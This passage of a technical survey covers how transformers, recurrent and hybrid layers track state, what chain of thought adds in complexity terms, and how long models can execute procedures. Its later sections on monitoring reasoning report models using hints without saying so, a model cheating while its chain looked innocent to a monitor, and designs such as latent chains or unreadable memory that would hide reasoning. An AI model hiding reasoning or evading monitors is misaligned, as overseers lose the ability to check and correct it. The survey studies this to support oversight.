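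The trained models showed this pattern. In later layers, probes could also read the correct state for exponentially longer sequences. Li and colleagues found no sign that the models applied one update per layer or used the constant-depth method for three objects, although a transformer could in principle use that method.

Some models used a variant of the tree. Their early layers worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and a tree then found the correct one among the rest. Transformers have trouble learning parity, but these models received a correct answer after every step, so each training sequence also contained many short examples.

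The order of the training data alone could determine whether a model learned the plain tree or the variant. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended to learn the plain tree if they were pretrained and the variant if they were not. Model size made little difference. Training on parity first led models to learn the variant, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the plain tree.

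Models with the plain tree generally learned faster and handled longer sequences. Both kinds of model had perfect accuracy up to roughly the training length, then dropped steeply. Limited depth is unlikely to explain the drop, because a tree needs just one more round for 200 updates than for 100. The models more likely learned a method that depends on the sequence lengths seen in training.

These tests can rule out methods, but several mechanisms could produce the same patterns. It is also unclear whether language models use trees when processing stories or code, since Li and colleagues trained their models specifically to track rearrangements.

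### How much training data it takes

Recurrent networks update their stored state with each token, so they don't need a tree. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps with learning. They trained a six-layer transformer and two single-layer recurrent networks on clock arithmetic, with clocks of 2 to 100 hours and sequences of up to 30 numbers. One recurrent network was an LSTM, a classic design, and the other was a dense state-space model, which multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current input.

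For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly. They tested each model on new sequences of the same lengths as in training. In all, the search took more than 200,000 training runs.

| Task, with sequences of 2 to 20 numbers | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour clock (parity), final answer only | not learned | 64 examples | 38 examples |
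| Five-hour clock, correct total given at each number | 2 million examples | 80 examples | 10 examples |

The transformer failed the parity task even when trained on nearly all of the roughly two million possible sequences. Both tasks are in TC0, so circuit bounds don't explain the difference. Transformers did much better on the five-hour clock when they could write down the running totals and read them back, or when every sequence had the same length. When every sequence had exactly 20 numbers, 9,200 examples were enough. Li and colleagues also used sequences of a single length, which may partly explain why their models learned a harder task.

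Ebrahimi and colleagues then divided the total data needed to train a separate model for each length by the data needed to train one model for all lengths. They call this ratio the sharing factor. A value above 1 means that examples of one length help with other lengths. On the five-hour clock with 2 to 10 numbers, the recurrent networks scored well above 1 when they received either the final answers or the total at each number. Transformers scored about 1 or less. Their lowest factor was 0.28, with written totals, so nine separate models together needed only 28% as much data as one joint model. The same pattern appeared for rearrangements of five objects.

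A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so whatever it learns from a short sequence also applies to a long one. Given the total at each number, the dense state-space model was almost perfect on sequences twice as long as those in training. The transformers were at or close to chance at that length in every setting. But these were small networks trained from scratch, and a pretrained model may need far fewer examples.

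### Chess moves and variables in code

Merrill and colleagues show that tracking a chess position can be as hard as tracking five cups. Their proof uses UCI notation, which records only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. As *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) explains, e2e4 means that whatever stands on e2 moves to e4, so a reader who doesn't know the position can't tell which piece moved. Merrill and colleagues put a black rook and four black queens side by side and translate each rearrangement of five objects into a fixed series of moves that permutes these pieces. Standard notation names the type of piece, which may make tracking easier.

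*Chess-World-Model* (2026) tests this kind of state tracking with a benchmark of 10 million games. The model receives the moves in UCI notation and has to work out the position without seeing the board. But a tree can combine 200 moves pairwise in eight rounds, so limited depth need not make a model with dozens of layers lose track of a real game.

Swapping variables in a program, as in the Python line `x, y = y, x`, creates the same tracking problem as the cup game. Programs also contain easier kinds of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test with four levels of difficulty.

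| Kind of assignment | Example | How to find the current value |
|---|---|---|
| set once | `let x = 4` | find the assignment |
| overwritten | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | find the latest assignment |
| changed relative to itself | `x = x + 3`, with wrap-around | add up the changes |
| swapped between variables | `x, y = y, x` | follow the values through the swaps |

In one experiment, models with 275 million parameters were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and then tested on sequences of up to 64,000. The transformers became less accurate on long sequences even at the easiest level, and on swaps they weren't fully accurate at the lengths used in training.

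Four commercial models from September 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Level three only requires addition with wrap-around, which is in TC0, so the limit on swaps can't fully explain the drop. Wording also mattered, at least for smaller open models, which did much better when the updates appeared as "magic numbers" in a text than when they appeared as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet.

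StateBench's two harder levels seem relevant to ordinary code. For a set of short Python functions, the StateBench study measured the share of steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. This share was very low for many functions but very high for many others. It is typically very high for the two harder levels too.

Models can also lose track after very few updates. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number and answer their guesses. It replied that the number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, and then higher than 70. Three guesses are far too few to use up the model's layers, so something else must have caused the mistake.

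### Recurrent layers that train in parallel

A recurrent network needs just one layer to follow the cups, because it computes a new state hₜ from the previous state hₜ₋₁ and the current input xₜ. Its depth grows with the input. The drawback is slow training, because a classic recurrent network has to work through a text one token at a time. State-space models avoid this with a linear update,

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

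where Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices. A chip can group the matrix products in a tree, just like the rearrangements of cups, and process many tokens at once.

Merrill and colleagues proved that two early designs, S4 and Mamba, are nevertheless in TC0. S4 uses the same matrix A at every step, so the products are powers of A. Mamba's matrices change with the input, but they are diagonal, so they scale each entry of the state separately. Multiplying them only requires multiplying ordinary numbers, and the order doesn't matter. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute both kinds of products, so neither design can track five cups through sequences of every length unless TC0 = NC1.

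They also trained models on three groups with 60 elements each: a 60-hour clock, a solvable group in which order matters, and the even rearrangements of five objects. A one-layer recurrent network learned to compose the rearrangements. Transformers, S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers did not, and they also did worse than the recurrent network on easier groups.

To track swaps, the matrix has to depend on the input and mix the entries of the state. Large matrices of this kind are expensive, but a layer called Gated DeltaNet uses a cheaper form. Apart from a decay factor, its matrix is

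A = I − βkkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number. Take a state with two entries, x and y, and let k = (1, −1)/√2. The update leaves x + y unchanged and multiplies x − y by 1 − β. If β = 1, the difference disappears and both entries become the average. If β = 2, the difference changes sign, so x and y swap places.

The original design limited β to values from 0 to 1. Grazzi and colleagues (2025) showed that doubling this range makes such layers much better at tracking states, because one eigenvalue of the matrix, 1 − β, can then be negative. In the StateBench experiments, Gated DeltaNet models with the wider range stayed accurate on swaps up to about ten times the training length, while those with the original range began to fail just beyond the training length. Both versions generalised perfectly on the other three levels. This was unexpected for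 wrap-around addition, because Grazzi and colleagues had proved that layers with the original range can't compute parity. However, their proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the StateBench study shows that rounding errors can make a state alternate between two values.

### Olmo Hybrid at full scale

Recurrent layers, however, have a fixed-size state, so they can't store every detail of a long text, whereas attention can look back at any token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two and proves that a hybrid can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone, assuming again that TC0 ≠ NC1. In the paper's example, a program repeatedly swaps the values of five variables that point to places in a long list of bits, and the model must then give the bit that one of them points to. Recurrent layers can follow the swaps, and attention can look up the bit.

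In small experiments, only the hybrid stayed almost perfect on this task as the list and the number of swaps grew. Restricting β to its original range lowered accuracy after 128 swaps to 57%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing a bit at random.

Merrill and colleagues then trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. Three of every four layers in the hybrid use Gated DeltaNet with the wider range. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. They estimate from smaller models that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

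If the gains came from better state tracking, code should benefit most, since programs constantly update variables. The scores don't show this.

| Test | Olmo 3, after pretraining | Hybrid, after pretraining | Olmo 3, final base model | Hybrid, final base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |

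The hybrid was worse than Olmo 3 at code after pretraining and only slightly better at the end. On a separate coding test, the final model was still slightly behind. It gained more on science questions and on finding information in long documents. At 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 on a retrieval test, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. Part of that gain came from a different way of adapting the model to long texts, since the hybrid scored 76.9 with Olmo 3's method. The new layers also replaced attention layers that covered only a limited window of recent tokens. This may have helped with long documents but is unlikely to have helped with short exam questions.

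StateBench gives more direct evidence. Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 both scored at chance on the swap problems at every length tested. The hybrid's layers can represent the solution, but ordinary pretraining didn't teach the model to apply it to them.

Merrill and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear why the ability to solve certain formal problems should improve a model's scores on unrelated benchmarks. They suggest that predicting text involves many small tasks, and that a more expressive model can learn more of them from the same data. That would fit the savings in training tokens, but it remains a hypothesis. Other large hybrids, including Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, use Gated DeltaNet or a close variant without the wider range for β. Such layers have a practical advantage even if they can't track swaps, because their memory use stays constant as the text gets longer.

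## Writing out the steps: what chain of thought adds

A transformer without recurrent layers can also follow five cups through a long series of swaps if it writes down the arrangement after each swap. Suppose the cups start in the order ABCDE and the first swap exchanges the first two. The model writes BACDE, and on the next pass this text enters the first layer just as the question did. To find the next arrangement, the model only has to look up the second swap and apply it to BACDE, and each later step is equally easy, however many swaps there are.

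Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never down. If a result first appears in layer 30, later positions can read it only from layer 31 upwards. To bring it back to layer 1, the model has to write it as a token. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 32,000 layer computations in sequence.

### How much a longer chain can compute

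What a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) uses CoT(r(n)) for the class of problems a transformer can decide in at most about r(n) written steps, where n is the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out what several of these classes contain.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
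|---|---|
| a constant number | nothing outside TC0 |
| proportional to log n | nothing outside L, the problems that need only about log n bits of memory |
| proportional to n | every regular language, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| polynomial in n | exactly P |
| no limit | anything that a computer can compute |

A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once. Parity and the cup game are both regular, so a linear chain is enough for them. Context-sensitive languages need memory proportional to the input's length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal with the result for P, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give the result for unlimited chains.

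Logarithmic chains add so little because a circuit can test every possible chain at once. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens and writes 2·log₂ n of them, always choosing the likelier one. Only n² chains are possible. For each one, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit reads the answer from it. This takes constant depth and polynomial size, so with a fixed vocabulary a logarithmic chain stays inside TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, tracking five cups takes a chain longer than logarithmic.

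For longer chains, the proofs simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step, the transformer writes down the machine's new state, the symbol it leaves on the tape and the direction the head moves. Before the next step, it adds up all the movements to find where the head is. It then finds the last step at which the head visited that cell, reads the symbol written at that step, and applies the machine's rules. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* simulates circuits instead, with about one written step per gate.

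These results give chain lengths that are sufficient. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest chains that would work, and their bounds for several algorithmic problems are tight up to logarithmic factors. Parity, for example, needs a chain proportional to the length of the string. But this result assumes hard attention, where each head reads a single position. Ordinary softmax attention can compute parity without a chain, given suitable weights, so we can infer little about language models from this bound.

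For softmax attention, the length of the shortest chain that can track five cups is still an open question. He and colleagues conjecture that it grows at least as fast as n/log n.

### Erasing the chain

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He and colleagues ask how well a trained model can perform without the content of its chain of thought. They compare the model's accuracy with the task's ceiling, the best accuracy constant-depth circuits can achieve. They prove three theorems that hold however the model was trained.

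Under the Necessity theorem, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if someone replaces the finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or copies of the question. The many passes that wrote the original chain no longer affect the answer, which comes from a single pass over the question and the replacement text.

According to the Depth theorem, no constant-depth circuit can imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (distributions with no chain in common), the distance between the real chains and the imitations is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that scores 90% on a task with a ceiling of 2%, the distance is at least 0.88. Training therefore can't compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens that works at every input length.

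The Locality theorem is about the answer that follows the chain. The model finishes all the serial work in the chain, then produces the answer in one pass from the question and the chain. A constant-depth circuit could therefore produce the answer from the same inputs.

#### Small models on rearrangements of five objects

He and colleagues tested the theorems on the word problem of A5, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects. If a slightly stronger version of TC0 ≠ NC1 holds, a transformer without chain of thought can reach at most 1/60 accuracy, or 1.7%, on random sequences, which is no better than guessing.

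Small transformers that learned to write the running product after every element were 100% accurate at every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced this chain of thought with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. They also trained models on sequences of 32 elements with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. These models scored 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

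The match with 1/60 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same thing happened on a 60-hour clock, which a single pass can handle. If a model has learned to copy its answer from the last written state, its accuracy collapses when that state is missing, whether or not the task needs a chain.

Models that never had a chain of thought provide a better test. He and colleagues trained them with the correct running product as the target at every position, then measured how far into a sequence they stayed at least 90% accurate. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers stayed that accurate for about 8, 30 and 110 elements. If each layer doubled this length, going from two layers to four would multiply it by 4, and going from four to eight would multiply it by 16. Both steps multiplied it by almost 4. However, the longest sequences tested had 128 elements, so the eight-layer model had little room to do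 better.

These figures are much higher than theory guarantees. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction needs 32 layers to follow 107 updates, while a trained transformer can follow about 110 with eight.

A collapse in accuracy doesn't prove that a model lacks the depth for a task, as results on another mathematical group show. This group combines the even rearrangements of four objects with addition modulo 5. A constant-depth circuit can solve its word problem, so limited depth doesn't rule out 100% accuracy. At 128 elements, however, the models without chain of thought got only 25% right. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and were guessing among the four remaining possibilities. A failure on A5 at any one length could also come from incomplete learning rather than insufficient depth.

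He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write only some of the running products. Even models that wrote every second product stayed at chance, and only the full chain worked. The partial chains probably failed because training with fewer intermediate targets is harder. Depth was sufficient, since a four-layer model that can follow 30 elements in one pass can also multiply two. The researchers take the failure as evidence that the chain has to grow with the input, but a chain with every second product also grows with the input.

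Because the theorems don't specify how long the inputs must be, results at 128 elements can neither confirm nor refute them. Experiments can show how far models of a given depth get in practice, and whether training finds the methods that theory allows. Written steps clearly help on both counts. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, found that even a one-layer transformer learned A5 on sequences of up to 100 elements when it wrote down each state. With pause tokens, a kind of filler, in place of the written states, it failed on the longer sequences. The chain-writing model also handled combinations of elements that had not appeared together in training, so it had probably learned the rule for a single update. Each state activated its own set of neurons in the model's later layers.

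#### Reasoning models on mathematics

He and colleagues then erased the chains of four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the harder AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 and 69 points, respectively. These losses show how much these models rely on their chains, but another model might solve more of the problems in one pass, and nobody knows the upper limit.

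Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens, however, was about as harmful as deleting the chain. Given only the first half of its chain on AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the problems right. The answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems, so the model had almost no ability to finish the remaining work in one pass.

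### When written steps fail

A model can write out every step and still get the wrong answer. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the same word problems in ordinary language. Each of the 60 elements had the name of an object's orientation, such as "Upright-North". The prompt listed the rotations to apply and where each one leads from every orientation, so a model only had to look up one entry per rotation. The table gives Qwen3-32B's scores with its full chain of thought.

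| Group behind the names | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even rearrangements of five objects | 62% | 29% | 4% |
| 60-hour clock | 60% | 14% | 1% |
| Even rearrangements of four objects, with a five-hour clock | 65% | 24% | 4% |

The complexity of the group made little difference. This makes sense, since the names didn't reveal that one of the tasks was clock arithmetic, and looking up table entries works equally well for all three. Limited expressivity can't explain the errors either, because a model that writes its steps is more than expressive enough to do four or eight lookups.

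If every lookup on the first task had the same independent chance of success, a score of 62% at four rotations would imply 38% at eight and 15% at 16. The actual scores fell faster. One likely reason is that He and colleagues stopped each chain after 2,048 tokens, which may be too few for a model that writes at length or rechecks its work. The scores therefore understate what Qwen3-32B could do with a higher limit, though four lookups can be written out in far fewer than 2,048 tokens.

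On some tasks, asking for written reasoning doesn't help or even hurts. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models that had no built-in reasoning phase.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
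| MMLU (general knowledge) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. They fit the idea that chains of thought help with long calculations and add little when a model mainly has to recall a fact, though the models may also have seen some of the science questions in training. On the programming test, the smallest model dropped from 74.4% to 45.7% when it reasoned first. The "direct" condition allowed 256 tokens for the program, which is itself a kind of written working, so the test compares a shorter way of writing out the work with a longer one.

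### Chains longer than those in training

The models that scored perfectly on A5 had trained at the same lengths that He and colleagues tested. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the evidence on longer reasoning problems as mixed, with several studies finding only limited success beyond the training lengths.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) offers an explanation. It considers an idealised learner that sees every example up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits. It proves that, with standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary, this learner is guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs only on problems in TC0, even if the transformer writes a chain of thought. A transformer with suitable weights can solve any problem in P by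 writing a chain, but under these conditions training doesn't reliably find weights that keep working on longer inputs.

In the Turing machine simulation, the model has to find the symbol in a cell by locating the last time the machine wrote there, among many earlier visits to the same cell. It may also have to copy long strings exactly. Neither operation generalizes reliably to longer texts.

Kraus and colleagues get round these obstacles by changing what the model writes. They give each tape cell its own name, called a signpost token, so the model can find a cell without counting positions. They also have the model record each change together with the old value. Suppose a variable starts at 4 and the record reads 4→2, 2→4, 4→7. Counting the start, the variable has become 4 twice and stopped being 4 twice, and has become 2 once and stopped being 2 once. It has become 7 once and never stopped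 being 7, so its value is 7. The model can work this out by counting, without knowing which change came last. With these two techniques, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length, using a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the machine's running time.

The new format needs more names as the problems grow, so it doesn't contradict the negative result. That result shows only that generalisation fails at some longer length, which could be far beyond anything people use. Still, the experiments support the practical advice. Transformers trained from scratch did not generalise to longer chains on parity, Boolean formulas or rearrangements, but the new format improved their generalisation. It also helped existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters when it appeared in their prompts.

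### Which examples teach a model to reason

Companies often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and leaves the steps up to the model. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied when this leads to a sensible chain of thought. In their task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer can't solve the task at every length in a single pass.

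At the start of training, the model steps forwards slightly more often than backwards and sometimes jumps to the other chain. Suppose 10% of its steps are jumps. If it starts five steps from the end and never goes backwards, it arrives without a jump 59% of the time. If it starts 50 steps away, that falls to 0.5%. After a jump, it is about equally likely to finish at the end of either chain, so the reward on long examples is almost random. A small improvement in the model's steps then hardly changes the reward, which leaves training with little signal to learn from.

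Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to go straight along the chain if a fixed share of its training examples start within a few steps of the end. The training time grows with the square of the chain length, and what the model learns also works for starting points further from the end than those in training. They also proved that if every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

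They found a similar pattern with a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of arithmetic equations. On test problems of difficulty 15, the model got 52.9% right after training only on problems of that difficulty, 96.2% after training on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture from 1 to 10. Training on only very simple problems did not work. In a version where the equations formed a single chain, an automated check found that 98 of 100 correct solutions used the same efficient method of tracing the chain back to its beginning and then calculating forwards.

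This result comes from one kind of task and a small model, but it shows that a model's failure to reason at length may come from its training examples, since the same architecture with the same freedom to write produced both the 52.9% and the 96.2%.

### How much models can do without writing

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured what models can do when they have to answer without reasoning in text. They gave 43 sets of questions to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). For each model, they estimated the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper typically needs for the questions that the model gets right half the time.

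GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If this trend continues, models will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. When difficulty was measured instead by the smallest number of reasoning tokens with which OpenAI's o3-mini solved a question, the doubling time was 437 days. GPT-5.5 could directly answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

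Three minutes of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of serial steps, because a person may spend the time recalling facts or doing calculations that a transformer can do in parallel. For some questions, the human times are also estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. The horizon is still useful for comparing models. With written reasoning, the horizon on software tasks has doubled about every 182 days, roughly twice as fast as the horizon without it.

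#### Filler tokens in mathematics

Filler tokens raise accuracy in mathematics, as they do when models chain facts. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Dots, meaningless Latin text and repeating the problem five times all worked about as well. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the model solved 90.6%, so filler closed only a small part of the gap.

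Results on generated arithmetic problems varied much more between models.

| Model | Direct answer | With filler (1 to 100) | Problem repeated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

Filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse, although it helped the same model on chained facts. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3, the changes with filler were too small to distinguish from chance. Repeating the problem was more reliable, probably because the later copies give the model useful text to process.

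None of this conflicts with the Necessity theorem. Filler adds parallel work, which can improve accuracy under the theorem as long as accuracy is below the ceiling. There is no evidence that models had reached the ceiling on these problems when they answered directly.

### Opaque serial depth

People who oversee AI models would like to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so the measure covers one forward pass.

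Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the elementary operations that must follow one another, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, or applying a simple function to one number. Counting layers would be cruder, because some layers do more than others. The count is based on the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network.

The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. After each hidden layer, a function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

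| Part | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply by weights (1), add four numbers (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply by weights (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |

A circuit can add four numbers in two stages, by adding them in pairs and then adding the two results. The four neurons in a layer work at the same time, so having four of them adds no depth of its own. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

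For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same kind of count gives upper bounds on depth from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters and 62 layers. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the context adds only 20.

A depth of 11,662 overstates how many steps of reasoning the model can take without writing them out. Most of these operations are parts of long sums, and a single useful step, such as looking up a fact, may take several layers with almost 200 operations each. The true depth could also be lower, because nobody can search through all possible circuits. The measure is more useful for comparing designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights. The same automatic method gave a depth of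 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model with a similar number of active parameters. Such comparisons need care, because the mixture-of-experts model also had 28 layers instead of 48, and the researchers measured it with a far shorter context.

### Why readable reasoning may not be honest

If a task needs more serial steps than fit into one pass, the model has to pass intermediate results through its tokens. Long calculations and plans should therefore leave traces in the text. This is the main reason to expect that people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought.

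The argument doesn't establish what the tokens mean, since the theorems by He and colleagues also hold for a chain written in a private code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect current chains to be readable because models first learn to imitate human writing, so the words in a chain mostly mean what people would mean by them. Reinforcement learning on final answers weakens this reasoning, since it rewards any text that leads to the right result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing a chain with a paraphrase to see whether the model still succeeds. If its accuracy drops, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

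Models can also make short decisions without writing them out. Brauer and colleagues review experiments in which researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt. Reasoning models often used the hint without mentioning it, and in some settings they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Using a hint takes very little serial work, so a model doesn't need to write it out. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, or to judge whether it is being tested, but they doubt it is enough for complex long-term scheming.

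Training can make the chain less reliable for monitoring. Brauer and colleagues also cite work in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model could keep cheating while its chain looked innocent to the monitor. But they also cite evidence that models struggle to evade a monitor without significant help when the task requires a chain.

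According to He and colleagues, a monitor that grades a chain in one pass can check it only if each step follows easily from the question and a few earlier steps. If the chain skips a long stretch of serial work, the monitor would have to redo that work, which makes the chain difficult to verify even if it is readable and every sentence in it is true.

A model's intermediate steps can sometimes be recovered from its activations when they don't appear in its text. The open model Kimi K2.5 can produce its own filler when told not to reason in words. On problems with chained equations, 25 self-written counting tokens raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 45.8%. A reader learns nothing from the filler, but in experiments with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, Brauer and colleagues recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values from the activations at the filler positions, using a language model to interpret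 the readings. The tasks were simple and had clear intermediate values, so it may be much harder to recover a plan this way.

### Designs that would hide longer reasoning

Some designs let a model reason for longer between readable points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how the depth grows with the number of layers L, the number of tokens T and the length D of the internal vectors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most like |
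|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with a latent chain of C steps | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

A latent chain replaces the written tokens with vectors. The model feeds its final vector back into the first layer without choosing a token. Each step then carries much more information. A Gemma 3 token is one of 262,144 possibilities, so it holds at most 18 bits, while a vector in the largest model has 5,376 numbers. If people can't interpret the vectors, the whole chain counts as hidden, and 1,000 latent steps would raise the bound for a model like the largest Gemma 3 from about 12,000 to about 12 million.

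He and colleagues point out that their theorems apply to vectors as well as tokens, so the number of latent steps must also grow with the input on a serial task. A latent chain of fixed length therefore can't replace a long written one at every input length.

Recurrent layers are a less clear case, because the bound in the table is for a classic recurrent network. Linear layers like those in Olmo Hybrid allow the tree shortcut, so their depth grows only with the logarithm of the text length. Hybrids with such layers should therefore be able to do far less hidden serial reasoning than a classic recurrent network.

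Memory that lasts between conversations could have the largest effect. If a model stores its notes as text, people can read them and the opaque depth stays the same. If it stores vectors, each session can continue an unreadable computation where the previous one stopped.

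## Carrying out a known procedure for hundreds of steps

A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle carry out a procedure of any length, but it still has to get each step right. To study execution errors, researchers give models tasks whose procedure the models already know, or state the procedure in the prompt.

### From step accuracy to step horizon

Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. If errors are independent, the model completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. The step horizon H is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H · ln p = ln s, so

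H = ln s / ln p.

If each step is 99% accurate, the horizon H for a 50% success rate is (−0.693)/(−0.01005), or about 69 steps. The horizon is much shorter if the task requires a higher success rate.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the decay of pᵗ to argue that models which produce text token by token are doomed on long answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Small gains in step accuracy could therefore explain the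 rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI agents complete.

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. If a model with 99% step accuracy caught and fixed nine in ten of its errors, its horizon would rise from 69 steps to almost 700. Clustered errors also lengthen the horizon, because more runs finish without an error for the same average error rate. If accuracy falls as the task goes on, the horizon is shorter than an estimate based on the first few steps.

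### A running sum with the plan supplied

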